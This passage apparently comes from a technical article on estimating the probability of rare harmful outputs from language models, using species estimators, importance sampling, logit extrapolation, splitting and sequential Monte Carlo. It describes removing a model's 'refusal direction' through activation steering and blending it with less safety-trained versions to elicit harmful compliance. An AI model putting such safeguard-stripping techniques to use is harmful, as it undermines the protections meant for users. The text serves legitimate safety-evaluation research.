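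Software testers have used species methods for years. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme treated each input as a specimen and each path through the code as a species. In his main example, the popular fuzzer AFL ran for a week on a library that decodes images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. It had caused no crashes. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million, and the Chao1 estimate was that AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach.

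Testers had previously relied on the time since the last new path was found, which is an unstable signal. It was 18 minutes after 12 hours of testing and only 31 seconds after 24 hours, even though discoveries had become almost ten times rarer by the Good-Turing estimate. An evaluator who stops because her last hundred runs showed nothing new relies on the same signal.

Chao1 also gave a wrong estimate in this experiment. The 12-hour figures implied about 6,370 paths in total. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate, which was supposed to be a lower bound, was probably almost 1,000 too high.

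Böhme proposes the chance of finding a new path as an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. The bound holds because an input that triggers a new bug would also count as a new species. But when a test has found no failures, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound. For 63.6 million independent inputs without a crash, it gives about 0.05 in a million, 150 times lower than the Good-Turing figure. Species methods are more useful to an evaluator who has already found some failures and wants to know what others remain.

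### Runs that reveal several failures at once

Good-Turing assumes that runs are independent and that each shows at most one type. A long agent episode can break the second assumption by producing several new failures together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program that enters a large, rarely used section of code on its 100th run, raising the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 runs gives 10.21. This estimates the average number of new pieces of code the next run will reach, and it can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

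They fix this by counting the runs that contain at least one singleton. Three runs in the imaginary program do, so the estimate is 0.03. If the 12 singletons in the earlier example had come from only four episodes, the estimated chance that the next episode shows something new would be 0.2% instead of 0.6%. In tests on eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. For safety, Good-Turing at least errs on the side of caution here, and the main drawback is unnecessary testing.

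Dependence between runs is a more serious problem. Eriksson points out that a collector tends to catch butterflies of the same species together, so each day, rather than each butterfly, should count as one independent observation. Similarly, repeated runs of one prompt should count as one observation. If an evaluator counts them separately, a failure that recurs on a single prompt won't be a singleton, and she will overestimate her coverage.

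Eriksson also describes a case that no estimator can handle. If all the animals live in one cave, a collector finds either every species or none. A model would pose the same problem if it behaved well except under one rare condition, where it failed in many ways. Until the test included that condition, the evaluator would see no failures that occurred exactly once, and so would have no sign that others remained to be found.

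### Why adaptive red teaming breaks the model

Species estimates also assume that the distribution stays the same throughout the test. Red teamers deliberately change it as they learn from each reply. If a team follows up each of its 12 singletons until it gets the same failure a second time, no singletons will remain and the estimated coverage will rise to 100%, even though the team has found nothing new. If the organisers reward only new types, the team will avoid repeats, nearly every type will be a singleton and the estimated coverage will be close to zero. In both cases the counts reflect the team's strategy more than the model's behaviour.

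Modern fuzzers adapt too, because they build new inputs from old ones that reached new code. Eight of Böhme's 11 forecasts were within one percentage point. But ten minutes into the run, he forecast that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, and it reached 83.3%. He attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the probability of discovering a particular error rises during an adaptive campaign, and introduced estimators that allow for this.

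It is not yet clear whether those corrections are good enough. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that earlier studies found species estimators usually set the reachable total too low, whereas the estimate after 12 hours in Böhme's example was too high. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before any results exist. They plan to test a proposal to trust the estimates only once as many types have been seen twice as have been seen once. The example with 12 types seen once and three seen twice is far from meeting that condition.

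An evaluator can allow some adaptation if she keeps it separate from the sampling. Bubeck and colleagues studied how to search a power grid for dangerous faults using several random sources of test cases. Each source has a fixed distribution, but the searcher chooses which one to draw from next, based on its estimated missing mass plus a bonus for uncertainty. A red team could treat each attack method as a source. But when failures are rare, the theoretical bonus would be much larger than the estimates. For a method with 1,000 of 3,000 runs, it would be about 40 percentage points, so the rule would divide the runs almost equally among the methods unless the team chose a much smaller bonus. A simpler plan is to let the red team search however it likes and estimate coverage from a separate random sample, in which nobody changes the prompts in response to results.

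### What it means for a test to be complete

Red teamers often use "coverage" in another sense. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe it as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Teams usually organise this view with a list of risk categories. At a 2024 exercise alongside a security conference, for example, red teamers tried to produce harmful outputs in six categories. Such a list helps teams remember to look for harms that a random sample of conversations would rarely include. Kennedy and colleagues argue that people from outside the developer will notice categories that its own staff leave out.

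A full list of categories is a poor guide to probability, though. If a team covered all ten of its categories by finding exactly one failure in each, Good-Turing would estimate its coverage of harmful behaviour at zero, because it would have seen each type of failure only once. This assumes that the tests were random draws and that each category counts as one type. A team could also find the few types that account for 99% of harmful outputs but miss a whole category, such as help with biological weapons, because it never tested for it.

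The evaluator can also estimate the share of types found, which gives a different figure. In the 2,000 conversations, they have seen 18 of an estimated 42 types, or 43%, but those types account for 60% of the harmful behaviour. The gap was larger in Böhme's example. After 12 hours, AFL had found an estimated 78% of the paths, and those paths accounted for 99.9993% of the inputs it was generating.

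Coverage of probability is the most useful of these measures for predicting how often users will meet a new kind of failure, if the test prompts resemble real use. But it doesn't account for how bad each failure is. If one unseen type of failure were giving a working recipe for a nerve agent, it could matter more than everything the evaluator had found, even if it happened in only 1 in 100,000 conversations. She can estimate coverage separately for severe failures, but they will be only a few of her 30 harmful outputs. If there are only two, of different types, her estimated coverage of severe failures is zero.

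## How can a rare output be measured without millions of samples?

The simplest way to measure how often a rare failure occurs is naive sampling, which means running the model as it is and counting the harmful outputs. If the true probability is *p* and the evaluator does *n* runs, the standard error of her estimate, as a share of *p*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the evaluator sees, which averages *np* for *n* runs at a failure rate of *p*. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures, or about a million runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that 10 million runs are needed.

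| True probability | Runs for a 50% standard error | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 million | 100 million |

These figures are for a single probability. Reaching the same 10% precision for each of 313 harmful requests, if each had an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, would require 313 million responses and a judge to score them all.

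### Drawing from a less safe model

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it samples from a proposal model, which fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 runs and the proposal model does so half the time. If the proposal model makes every harmful output 5,000 times as common, the evaluator can count each one as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 runs, the proposal model would produce about 250 harmful outputs, which count as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that estimate. Sampling the original model directly would take about five million runs to reach the same precision.

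In practice, the proposal model makes some harmful outputs much more common and others only slightly more common, so each output needs its own correction. Write *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) for the probabilities that the original and proposal models give to output *y*, and let *h*(*y*) be 1 if *y* is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by *Q*(*y*) gives

$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[w(y)\,h(y)\right], \qquad w(y)=\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

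The evaluator draws *n* outputs from the proposal model and averages *w*(*y*)*h*(*y*), where *w* is the weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests would be correct, as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful output that the original can. Any single test may still be far off.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y \frac{P(y)^2\,h(y)}{Q(y)} - p^2\right).$$

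The sum becomes very large when the original model produces a harmful output fairly often and the proposal model hardly ever does. The ideal proposal model would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this model without already knowing *p*, so the practical aim is a model that fails often and in the same ways as the original.

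Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show how the number of draws depends on the distance from this ideal. Call the ideal distribution *P*<sub>harm</sub>. The evaluator needs roughly

$$n \approx e^{D}, \qquad D = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{harm}}}\left[\ln\frac{P_{\text{harm}}(y)}{Q(y)}\right],$$

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With the ideal proposal model, *D* is zero and one draw is enough. If the evaluator simply draws from the original model, *D* is ln(1/*p*), so she needs about 1/*p* draws, which is the usual cost of naive sampling.

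### How Angell and colleagues build the proposal model

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by changing the model under test. They begin with activation steering, which alters the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They average these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages points along a "refusal direction" *r*, which they scale to length 1. While the model generates text, they remove part of each activation *h* along that direction:

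$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\, r r^{\top} h.$$

Setting *λ* = 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting *λ* = 1 removes the refusal direction completely, without any training. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs, but they may be ones the original model would never write.

To keep the steered model close to the original, the method averages the two models' probabilities for each next token, with weight *α* on the original and 1 − *α* on the steered model. When *α* is above zero, the mixture can produce any output that the original model can, which importance sampling requires.

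They can also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. The remaining tokens then come from the original model, so they don't change the weight. This works well for refusals, because a model's first few words often determine whether it will comply.

The last step is to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues want the combination with the smallest *D*, the quantity that Chatterjee and Diaconis use to predict the number of draws. They can't sample from the ideal distribution, so they use the cross-entropy method. They generate responses with randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones and weight them as in importance sampling. They then pick the settings that make these responses most probable on a weighted average. Scoring a new combination only requires running existing responses through the models again. For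 each model, they choose one combination using 10% of the prompts and then apply it to all the prompts.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the five models and 313 requests from the repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they drew 1,000 responses from each proposal model and compared the estimates with counts from 10,000 ordinary responses. Most estimates were close to the counts. They claim that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 1 in 10,000.

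The comparison can't really confirm that last claim. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, an estimate from 10,000 responses has a standard error as large as that probability. Even ten failures would give an estimate of 0.1% with a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are less reliable for very rare outputs.

The comparison also left out requests with no harmful response among the 10,000, which were 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. It therefore could not show whether importance sampling had greatly overestimated the risk of any of these requests. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would be included only if it happened to produce a harmful response, and its measured rate would then be at least ten times too high. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 and above,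 but much weaker evidence below that.

Importance sampling estimates can evidently identify riskier wordings of a request, which gives the method some further support. Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and, for each, chose the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. They then drew 100 ordinary responses to each version. For Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of the chosen paraphrases produced at least one harmful response, compared with 11% of the original requests. The figures were 64% and 17% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 31% and 5% for Phi-4.

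The method also worked for behaviours unrelated to refusal. Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they used 20 harmless but leading prompts, such as a question about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. This time they added a steering vector for the trait, and another model judged whether each response was coherent and showed the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. They had chosen prompts that produced these traits often enough to count, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on ordinary prompts.

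*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from an independent test of the method. The test used three harmful requests with Llama-3.1-8B, taking 1,024 samples and averaging five repetitions.

| Topic of request | Count from 10,000 samples | Importance sampling estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% too low |
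| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% too low |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% too high |

With the same number of samples, naive sampling would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. But the proposal model in this test produced harmful responses in only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of draws, which is less often than the original model for the first two requests and only slightly more often for the third. Importance sampling helps little when the proposal model is about as safe as the original. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as well as its inventors did. Still, an evaluator who followed the published procedure could end up with a similarly poor proposal model.

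### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Goodfire, an AI research company, uses a method called model diff amplification to expose rare side effects of training. The method compares a model's logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens, which are then converted into probabilities) before and after a training update, and adds a multiple of the difference to the later logits. This exaggerates whatever the update changed, so evaluators can find behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples by drawing far fewer. The method doesn't measure how often the unmodified model shows that behaviour.

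Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, is designed to estimate that rate. It blends the logits of a model with those of a less safety-trained version:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

The blend is the original model at *α* = 1 and the unsafe model at *α* = 0. The evaluator measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of *α* where compliance is common enough to count, then extends the trend to *α* = 1. In experiments that blended Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a version of it without its refusal direction, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as *α* rose, once the rate was below 50%.

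Suppose the blend complies 40% of the time at *α* = 0.4 and 4% of the time at *α* = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold over a step of 0.2, so extending the line gives 0.4% at *α* = 0.8 and 0.04% for the original model. Small measurement errors grow as the line is extended. If the evaluator had measured 2% instead of 4% at *α* = 0.6, she would have predicted 0.005% for the original model, eight times lower. Measuring at more values of *α* reduces this problem, but nobody can check whether the line stays straight where failures are too rare to count.

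The method's developers claim that it needs up to 30 times fewer runs than naive sampling. They tested it on requests from a benchmark of 200 that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to predict which of these requests would get a harmful response at least once in 100,000 runs, and its score was the probability that it ranked a request that did above one that didn't. This score measures whether the estimates are in the right order, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would score just as well. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests, and the saving in estimating their probabilities could be quite different.

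Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use. It is unclear which method would perform better if both were set up well.

Extrapolation can give the wrong rate because the unsafe model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model calls the user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 runs and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". As the blend moves towards the unsafe version, only "numbskull" becomes more common. The evaluator would extrapolate to one insult in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. One proposed remedy is to cap how much the unsafe version can raise the probability of any token, so that "numbskull" doesn't displace other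 insults. The cap would have to vary from token to token, because even if a fixed cap let each token's probability no more than double, some 100-token outputs could become 2<sup>100</sup> times as likely.

### When the proposal model misses half the risk

Importance sampling has the same weakness. Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 runs. Half of these responses are plain instructions, and the other half hide the same information in a short story. The proposal model gives plain instructions in half its draws but writes a harmful story only once in 100,000 draws.

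In 500 draws, there is a 99.5% chance that no harmful story appears. If none does, the evaluator sees about 250 sets of instructions, each with a weight of 0.0001, and estimates a probability of 1 in 20,000. This is half the true value, which lies outside her 95% interval of about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 18,000. In the other 0.5% of tests, a harmful story appears with a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true value. These rare overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates on average, so the method is unbiased, but nearly every evaluator who uses it will report half the true risk.

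The usual checks do not detect this problem. The weights of all draws, including harmless ones, should average 1, and here the average is very close to 1 because harmful stories make up only 0.005% of the original model's responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is an unreliable check. They suggest checking instead that the largest weight is a small enough share of the total, with a threshold of perhaps 1%. This example passes, at about 0.4%, and they give a counterexample in which the check fails for the same reason. Their formula for the number of draws gives about 220, which is too few here because the formula works only when the harmful outputs have fairly similar weights.

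Comparing the estimate with 10,000 ordinary samples wouldn't reveal the error either. The evaluator would expect an average of one failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and half a failure if it is 1 in 20,000, a difference too small to detect with that many samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful story, she would need about 60,000 samples from the original model or 300,000 from the proposal model, so the proposal model is worse than naive sampling for this kind of failure.

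Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same problem. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a proposal distribution that covers one dangerous region but misses another can produce a low estimate with a misleadingly small measured error. Their example uses a bell curve with danger in both tails and a proposal centred on one of them. If danger begins 4 standard deviations above the average and 3.6 below it, a proposal centred on the upper tail will almost always give an estimate of about a sixth of the true probability.

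Liu and colleagues showed that an accurate estimate can become unreliable when the definition of harm changes. They used the method of Angell and colleagues to estimate how often a small story-writing model would produce a story above a certain toxicity score. The estimate was within about 3% of the reference value. When they lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the new estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal model, which wrote the samples, was designed for the most toxic stories and produced too few milder ones. An evaluator who decides after the test to count milder outputs as harmful should therefore build a new proposal model.

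Very low estimates may also be too low. Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at 5 in a trillion for one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but at 0.15% for a paraphrase of it. The first estimate means that Phi-4 would almost never write the harmful responses that the steered model wrote. Phi-4 might more often write other harmful responses that the steered model missed.

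The best protection is to use several proposal models that fail in different ways. Angell and colleagues mention fine-tuning and prompting as other ways to make an unsafe model. The evaluator can also take a one-off failure from ordinary testing, calculate the probability that each model gives to that exact output, and compare its weight with those of the harmful outputs she has drawn. In the example, a harmful story would have a weight of 5 and the instructions a weight of 0.0001, so she would see that the proposal model neglects such stories. This check works only for kinds of failure she has already seen.

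### Long outputs and unstable weights

A response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences between the models build up as the response gets longer. If each token adds 0.01 to *D*, the formula from Chatterjee and Diaconis suggests about 3 draws for a response of 100 tokens, 22,000 for 1,000 tokens and 485 million for 2,000 tokens.

Mixing in some of the original model at every token limits the ratio at each token, but the limit on the product of these ratios is too loose to be useful over a long response. With equal shares, no ratio can exceed 2, yet the product over 100 tokens could in theory reach 2<sup>100</sup>. It is safer to choose one of the two models at random to write each whole response. If the original model writes a tenth of the responses, and the evaluator calculates the weights for this combined source, no weight can exceed 10. This keeps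 the estimate from varying too much, though it finds the missed stories no faster than naive sampling would.

Liu and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a toxic story, which was 1.24 in 100,000. Each test used 14,336 samples. Only 11% of the tests gave an estimate of zero, compared with about 84% expected from naive sampling. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, larger than the 2.9 expected from naive sampling. Unstable weights may have produced a few very high estimates, which probably cancelled out the benefit of finding toxic stories more often.

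Judge errors can also make the estimate jump suddenly. In the example with 500 draws, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 2, or 20,000 times the weight of a set of harmful instructions. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which is forty times the true probability. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would make at least one such mistake in about 22% of tests. The evaluator should read the flagged outputs with the largest weights before trusting the estimate.

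Switching back to the original model early keeps the weights stable however long the response is, since only the first few tokens affect them. But it can't make harm more common in the samples if the harm depends on a choice the model makes much later, such as an agent's decision to delete a file after 200 steps. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first, but they also give formulas for reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight must include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios from all of the model's turns, and a simulated user writes the other turns.

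### Who can use these methods?

To calculate a weight, an evaluator needs the probability that the original model, under the sampling settings users get, assigns to text written by another model. Activation steering also requires access to the model's internals, and logit path extrapolation needs the full logits of two models. Outside researchers can do all this with open models, but usually only the developer can do it with a closed model that returns only text. Developers are also likely to have earlier, less safety-trained versions of the same model, which are natural choices for proposal models.

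Outside evaluators who can't see token probabilities can still apply importance sampling to the inputs. If they know how likely each input is in the distribution they care about, they can test failure-prone inputs more often and reweight the results. Kim and colleagues tested models, including the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on mathematics problems with changeable numbers. A small set of values caused most of the errors. In one problem, inputs such as 35 × 43 accounted for about 82% of Gemini's failures. Concentrating on failure-prone values required up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

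Harmful requests have no simple list of values to search. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often small models rank a particular token first, in cases where the probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, so the estimate was zero. They argue that a safety evaluation may reasonably penalise such underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a real failure can be worse than wasting testing effort.

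## What other rare-event estimators exist, and how is their accuracy checked?

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. Suppose an evaluator has a score *s* that rises as a response gets closer to being harmful. She sets a series of thresholds, *L*<sub>1</sub> to *L*<sub>*K*</sub>, the last of which marks a harmful response. A response that passes the last threshold also passes all the others, so

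$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

An evaluator draws a batch of responses, records the share that pass the first threshold and discards the rest. She then refills the batch with varied copies of the responses that passed and repeats the process with the next threshold. She multiplies the shares from all the thresholds to get her estimate.

For example, six steps with a probability of 0.1 each make one in a million. If she uses 1,000 samples at each step, about 100 will pass, and the relative variance of each share is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1), or 0.009. The relative variances of the six shares roughly add up, so the relative standard error of the product is

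$$\sqrt{6 \times 0.009} \approx 23\%.$$

Naive sampling would need about 18 million samples to match the accuracy of splitting with 6,000 here. The number of steps matters little unless it is very small. With the same 6,000 samples, 20 steps of probability 0.5 each would give an error of 26%, but two steps of probability 0.001 each would give 82%.

These figures are valid only if each batch is an independent sample of the responses that passed the previous threshold. Real batches consist of copies, which resemble each other. If the last batch descends from only two or three of the original responses, the true error is much larger than the 23% the formula gives.

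### Choosing which partial responses to continue

The easiest way to make varied copies of a response is to stop the model partway, copy what it has written and let it finish each copy differently. Liu and colleagues do this in Weighted Ensemble, the method they were promoting when they tested importance sampling. Weighted Ensemble starts many responses at once, pauses them at regular checkpoints and sorts them into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of copies, even if the group had few responses before.

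Suppose 1,000 partial responses each have a weight of 1/1,000, and ten of them look likely to end in harm. The method makes 500 copies of those ten and keeps 500 of the other 990. Each group keeps its total weight, so the 500 copies share 0.01 and get 0.00002 each, while the 500 others share 0.99 and get 0.00198 each. If 25 of the copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimated probability of harm is 25 × 0.00002, or 1 in 2,000.

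The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator sorts the responses, because each group keeps its total weight and the original model writes every token. But poor sorting can make the estimate very noisy. If dangerous openings end up in the ordinary group, a single harmful response from that group will count 99 times as much as one from the promising group. When the evaluator draws equally many samples from the two groups, though, no response can count more than twice as much as it would in naive sampling, so the method avoids the enormous weights that sometimes make importance sampling unreliable.

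Liu and colleagues sort early partial responses by the model's internal activations, which may indicate whether the finished response will be harmful, and switch to the judge's score later. The judge's score is nearly useless early in a response, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same polite sentence. It can also be misleading, since a refusal that begins by naming a poison may score as more harmful than a poison recipe that begins as a story.

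The table compares several ways of sorting on the toxic-story problem also used to test importance sampling. The true probability in that problem was about 1.24 in 100,000. The last column shows how many naive samples one sample from each method is worth.

| Sorting of partial stories | Standard deviation of the estimate | Efficiency compared with naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 in 100,000 | 0.18 |
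| By toxicity score | 4.8 in 100,000 | 0.38 |
| By activations, then toxicity score (best version) | 2.0 in 100,000 | 2.2 |

The best of several versions was only as good as naive sampling with about twice as many runs, and its standard deviation was still larger than the probability it was estimating. Another version that used activations did no better than naive sampling. On the three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble's estimates differed from the reference values by 14%, 16% and 26%. They were more accurate than importance sampling's estimates in the same test, but naive sampling would probably have been more accurate on the first two requests.

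Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. In the test with a lower toxicity threshold, both methods reused their old samples. Importance sampling's estimate was 58% too low, while one version of Weighted Ensemble that sorted by activations came within about 1% of the new reference value.

### Learning where a response is heading

Sequential Monte Carlo methods keep a population of partial samples and repeatedly copy the promising ones and drop the others. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns the intermediate score used to choose between them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that a learned "twist function" estimates the expected future value of the final score at each step. If the final score is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the ideal twist *ψ* is the probability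 that a partial response will end in harm.

The twist can also guide the choice of tokens, by multiplying each token's probability by the ratio of the twist after the token to the twist before it. Suppose a partial response has a 0.1% chance of ending in harm. The word "Sure" would come next with probability 0.2% and would raise that chance to 40%. The guided model then chooses "Sure" with probability

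$$0.002 \times \frac{0.4}{0.001} = 80\%.$$

With a perfect twist at every token, the guided model would write only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the original model does, which would make it the ideal proposal model for importance sampling.

But the twist function has to learn from examples, and there are hardly any when harm is very rare. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* tries to solve this problem by repeatedly retraining the base model to make the target outputs more likely. Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng, who also worked on Weighted Ensemble, took a different approach in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), this method trains the twist function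 on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. It therefore applies the idea of splitting to training, so that the twist function can learn before any response is harmful enough to count.

Tests of twisted sequential Monte Carlo without this curriculum have been discouraging. In the toxic-story test, its estimates had a standard deviation of 4.3 in 100,000, making it less than half as efficient as naive sampling. It also estimated zero probability of a harmful answer to the request about illegal goods, which Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully once in 400 runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tried a version that looks a few tokens ahead instead of learning a twist function. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, this version averaged 0.87 times the efficiency of naive sampling. These tests come from papers that propose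 competing methods, so they may not show twisted sequential Monte Carlo at its best.

### Hard words in children's stories

Other estimators change complete responses a little at a time. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used one from physics, called transition path sampling, to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. Text with a score of 1 suits a child of five or six, and text with a score of 14 suits a university student.

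The method starts with one continuation of a fixed opening about a rhinoceros. It cuts the continuation at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours harder text. After many steps, a text's chance of appearing is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its difficulty. Dorman and colleagues ran this at ten strengths of bias towards hard text and ten towards easy text, then combined and reweighted the results to recover the original probabilities.

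For comparison, Dorman and colleagues drew 4.2 million ordinary continuations, using about as many tokens as the biased runs. Ordinary sampling rarely went beyond the range of difficulty in the training stories, while the biased runs reached texts with probabilities orders of magnitude lower. The lowest estimates are rough, and some changed by nearly their full value when the number of steps was doubled. The researchers still consider them likely to be of the right order of magnitude, but these estimates can't be checked by counting because the ordinary samples contain too few such texts or none.

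The texts that scored hardest on the index were nonsense. In one, the name of a character called Trurururu grows until the syllable "ru" fills the rest of the story. The index counts this as one extremely long word, and the model gives such repetition a surprisingly high probability once it has started. This finding is useful in practice because software can count repeated tokens while the model is writing, whereas the index can only be computed on complete sentences.

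This version of the method doesn't need token probabilities, so outsiders could use it on a closed model if the provider lets them restart a response from the middle. It needs a measure that changes gradually, such as readability. An agent either deletes a file or doesn't, so a rule that favours "more harmful" versions can't distinguish between them until one includes a deletion. Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute that correlates with the harm, and a poor substitute would cause the same trouble as a poor score in splitting.

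### Estimating an event that never appears

All these methods must produce the failure to count it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether an evaluator could estimate a failure's probability without a single example of it. Several later studies of language models adopted Wu and Hilton's formulation of this estimation problem.

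Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on a problem small enough for the true answer to be measured directly. Each input is a string of tokens drawn independently from a stated distribution, such as Spanish words, hexadecimal characters or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. The models have one, two or four layers and run at temperature 0, so all the randomness comes from the input. The event is that the model ranks one chosen token first. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so naive sampling would usually miss the event.

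Two of their four methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that trigger the token. The other two extrapolate from activations. The simpler of these fits a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's logit and the highest logit, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero.

The more interesting one is quadratic logit decomposition. It records the model's last activation vector, from which the model computes its logits, for *n* ordinary inputs. After rescaling the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it finds the shortest vector that would make the model choose the target token. It then splits every recorded vector into a part along that direction, *a*, and the remainder, *b*, and combines each *a* with every *b*:

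$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ makes the model choose the token}\}.$$

This turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and sorting the *a* parts makes it possible to count the successes without checking every pair. Suppose the model chooses the token only when *a* and *b* both have unusual values, and each value occurs independently in one of every 10,000 inputs. The true probability is then one in 100 million, and there is a 99.9% chance that no recorded vector has both. But about six or seven vectors will have an unusual *a*, and about six or seven an unusual *b*. Combining them gives about 43 successful pairs out of 4.3 billion, which is the correct one in 100 million.

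In Wu and Hilton's tests, the two importance sampling methods were the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve method was barely better than the stand-in for naive sampling, which used one well-chosen constant as the estimate for every token. The importance sampling method that treats input tokens separately did better on smaller models, while the one that allows for combinations of tokens did better on larger models.

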